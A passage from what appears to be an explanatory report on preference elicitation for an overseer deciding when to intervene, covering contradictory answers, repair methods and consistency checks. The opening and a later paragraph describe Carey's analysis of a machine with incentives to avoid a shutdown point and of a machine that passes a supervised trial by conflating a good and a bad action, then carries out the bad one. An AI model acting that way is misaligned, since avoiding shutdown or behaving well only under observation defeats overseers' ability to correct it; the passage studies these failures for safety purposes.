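- Paying the machine whatever it would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the shutdown point has a small cost, but fails if avoiding it brings a small gain.

Carey adds that a wrong prior can cause the same problems as a wrong reward function. An overseer who gives A no weight expects to learn nothing by deferring and will treat any order to intervene at 0.3 as a slip, because no number of orders can raise a weight of zero. If the overseer instead gives A a weight of 0.001 and people are right 95% of the time, three independent orders are enough to make A more likely than B. Carey therefore favours a small, separately verified shutdown mechanism that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

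### Repairing contradictory answers

Errors and changes of mind can leave the preference set empty, because no preferences fit every answer. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini, 2015) criticises earlier minimax-regret methods for being unable to handle contradictory answers. Its program, CLEO, allows "soft consistency", meaning that the best-fitting preferences may conflict with some answers. A Bayesian method instead treats every answer as evidence that could be wrong.

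Suppose stakeholders want intervention at forecasts of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, but not at 0.1 or 0.3. No threshold fits these preferences, because intervening at 0.2 requires a threshold below 0.2, and not intervening at 0.3 requires one above 0.3. Different ways of resolving the inconsistency give different thresholds.

| Repair | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Break as few answers as possible | 0.1 to 0.2, or 0.3 to 0.4 |
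| Keep the total size of the conflicts as small as possible | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Bayesian, any answer wrong 14% of the time | Average of 0.25, with 80% of the weight on 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Bayesian, errors more likely near the threshold | Most likely around 0.25 |

(The size of a conflict is the distance from the threshold to the forecast in the question. The Bayesian average starts from equal weight on every threshold between 0 and 0.5.)

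Allowing some slack produces a set, so the overseer can still use minimax regret or maximality without adding probabilities. A Bayesian repair produces weights for averaging and shows how much doubt remains, but it requires a model of the errors. The last row of the table seems the most realistic, since Boerstler and colleagues found that people contradict themselves most on close calls. CLEO did better than a leading Bayesian program when every feature of the options was yes-or-no, but that result compares only two programs, and a better error model could reverse it.

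Neither repair shows whether the stakeholders made a mistake or are undecided. If they have no exact threshold, the range from 0.2 to 0.3 belongs in the threshold band, and replacing it with 0.25 would hide their uncertainty.

### Checking the answers

The simplest check is to repeat a few questions, ideally both within a session and weeks apart. If each answer is independently wrong 14% of the time, two answers to the same question disagree 24% of the time, however long the gap. If they disagree 10% of the time within a session but 24% of the time after two weeks, some preferences have probably changed. Repetition won't reveal a bias that affects every answer, so the overseer has to change the type of question to find one. The tuberculosis group's threshold fell from 51% to 36% when the question type changed.

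The overseer can also set some choices aside, estimate preferences from the rest, and check how well those estimates predict the choices set aside. The overseer should compare their accuracy with how consistently stakeholders answer. If stakeholders repeat their usual choice on hard questions only 86% of the time, predictions that are right 85% of the time are about as good as possible.

Testing a system by comparing its predictions with people's choices can fail when the system misdescribes those choices. Carey discusses a proposal in which a machine follows human instructions for a trial period, then acts alone if it predicted them accurately. Suppose the machine treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human keeps choosing the good one, the machine correctly predicts "that action" every time, and after the trial it carries out the bad one. A factory overseer might make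 the same mistake by recording both a short pause and a permanent closure as "intervene". Someone outside the system should therefore check a plain-language description of what people chose.

The last check is for missing hypotheses. If a stakeholder makes a choice that is impossible under the overseer's model, Freedman and colleagues recommend falling back on a safe default. The overseer can then widen the preference set until it fits past answers. Suppose stakeholders complain about an intervention at 0.55 when the set stops at 0.5. Extending the set only to 0.55 would allow the same mistake at 0.6, again with a calculated regret of zero. Extending it to 1 would leave the overseer undecided at 0.6, with a reason to ask.

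Widening the set to fit every answer would bring back the problem with random error, where 100 noisy answers produced a band from 0.02 to 0.75. The overseer can instead drop the most extreme answers. Keeping the middle 80% of those noisy ratios gives a band from about 0.06 to 0.47, which doesn't grow as more people answer. But this would also exclude a real minority whose threshold is 0.7. Before dropping the extreme answers, the overseer should ask those people again. If their answers were noise, most will move back towards the middle, whereas people who really hold an unusual view will tend to repeat it.
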